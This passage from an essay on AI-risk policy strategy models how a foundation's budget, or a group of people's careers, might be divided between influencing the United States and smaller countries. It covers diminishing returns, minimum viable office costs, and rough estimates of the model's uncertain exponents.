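If the United States has a weight of 50 and each of twenty smaller countries has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 70, and the smaller countries together get 20/70 of the budget, or about 29 percent. With $7 million, the foundation would spend $5 million on the United States and $100,000 on each of the others. If the United States had a weight of only 7, the smaller countries would together get 20/27, or about 74 percent, even though the United States would still have seven times the weight of any other country.

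Other funders' spending also matters, because returns diminish as total spending rises. Suppose other funders already spend $60 million on the United States and nothing on the twenty smaller countries (invented figures). With weights of 50 and 1, the foundation should give all of its $7 million to the smaller countries, at $350,000 each. This is the strongest numerical argument for funding work outside the superpowers, but it depends on the smaller countries having good projects that nobody else would fund.

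The result also depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If impact grows with the square root of spending, each country's best share of the budget is proportional to the square of its weight. The United States then counts for 2,500 and the twenty others together for 20, so the twenty get 0.8 percent of the budget instead of 29 percent. If returns don't diminish at all, the United States gets everything.

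Logarithmic returns are unrealistic for very small grants. They make the first dollar in each country infinitely valuable, but an office with too little money for one good employee may achieve nothing. If a useful office costs at least $300,000 a year, giving each of the twenty countries $100,000 would waste $2 million. The foundation could instead pay for up to six offices or leave the money in Washington.

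Spreading money also works less well when projects overlap. If twenty small governments run the same trial of incident reporting, Congress will learn much less from the twentieth trial than from the first. The foundation would do better to fund a reporting trial in one country, early detection of engineered viruses in another and open research in a third.

A group of people can divide their careers in the same way. If a hundred people with the same skills wanted to reduce the risk, weights of 50 and 1 would mean that about 71 of them should work on the United States. But people's skills and citizenships differ, so the Dutch civil servant may belong among the other 29 even if most newcomers should work on American policy.

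### The least certain inputs

Small errors in a and b change the comparison a lot. For a country one-fiftieth the size of the United States, raising a by 0.1 makes the American option about 1.5 times better relative to the smaller country, and raising b by 0.1 favors the smaller country by the same factor.

| Input | Effect on the comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| a, how fast value grows with size | An increase of 0.5 makes the US about 7 times better | Expert opinion, and who has legal authority over developers |
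| b, how fast ease falls with size | An increase of 0.5 makes the smaller country about 7 times better | A few counts of meetings and seats |
| q minus k, the chance of spreading less the chance of backlash | Each percentage point adds half the value of the American option | Almost none for AI |
| Personal effectiveness | Multiplies the result directly | Varies by person |

No one has measured the exponent a directly. The Effective Institutions Project's *Navigating the new reality in DC* reports that nearly half of the experts in the project's latest survey named the US president, Congress or both among the world's five most important institutions. This suggests informed people would choose a fairly high value for a for many policies, but we can't calculate the exponent from a ranking of importance.

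ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers give a rough estimate of b, if ease means how many politicians one employee can meet. Each employee met nearly seven times as many politicians in Canada as in the United States, which has about eight times Canada's population, so b is about 0.9. If meetings with congressional staff count equally, the ratio falls to 1.3 at most, and b to 0.14 or less. With a = 1, the United States is only about 1.4 times better than a country one-fiftieth its size if b is 0.9, but about 29 times better if b is 0.14. The result therefore depends heavily on how staff meetings are counted, and neither estimate measures whether a meeting changed a policy.

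The value of b also determines how high q has to be. With a = 1.5, a small country needs a q of 1.7 percent if b is 1, but about 14 percent if b is 0.5. Nobody has a reliable estimate of q for any AI policy, and k is at least as hard to estimate.

Better data could narrow some of these ranges. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to estimate cost-effectiveness, rules out randomised trials for this kind of work and recommends estimating intermediate outputs instead. A foundation could pay for the same campaign in several countries and count the amendments, budget changes and laws that followed. These counts would be much better evidence about b than the number of meetings. The civil servant in The Hague can test her effectiveness more cheaply by applying for a few jobs in Washington and seeing whether anyone offers her one with real influence.
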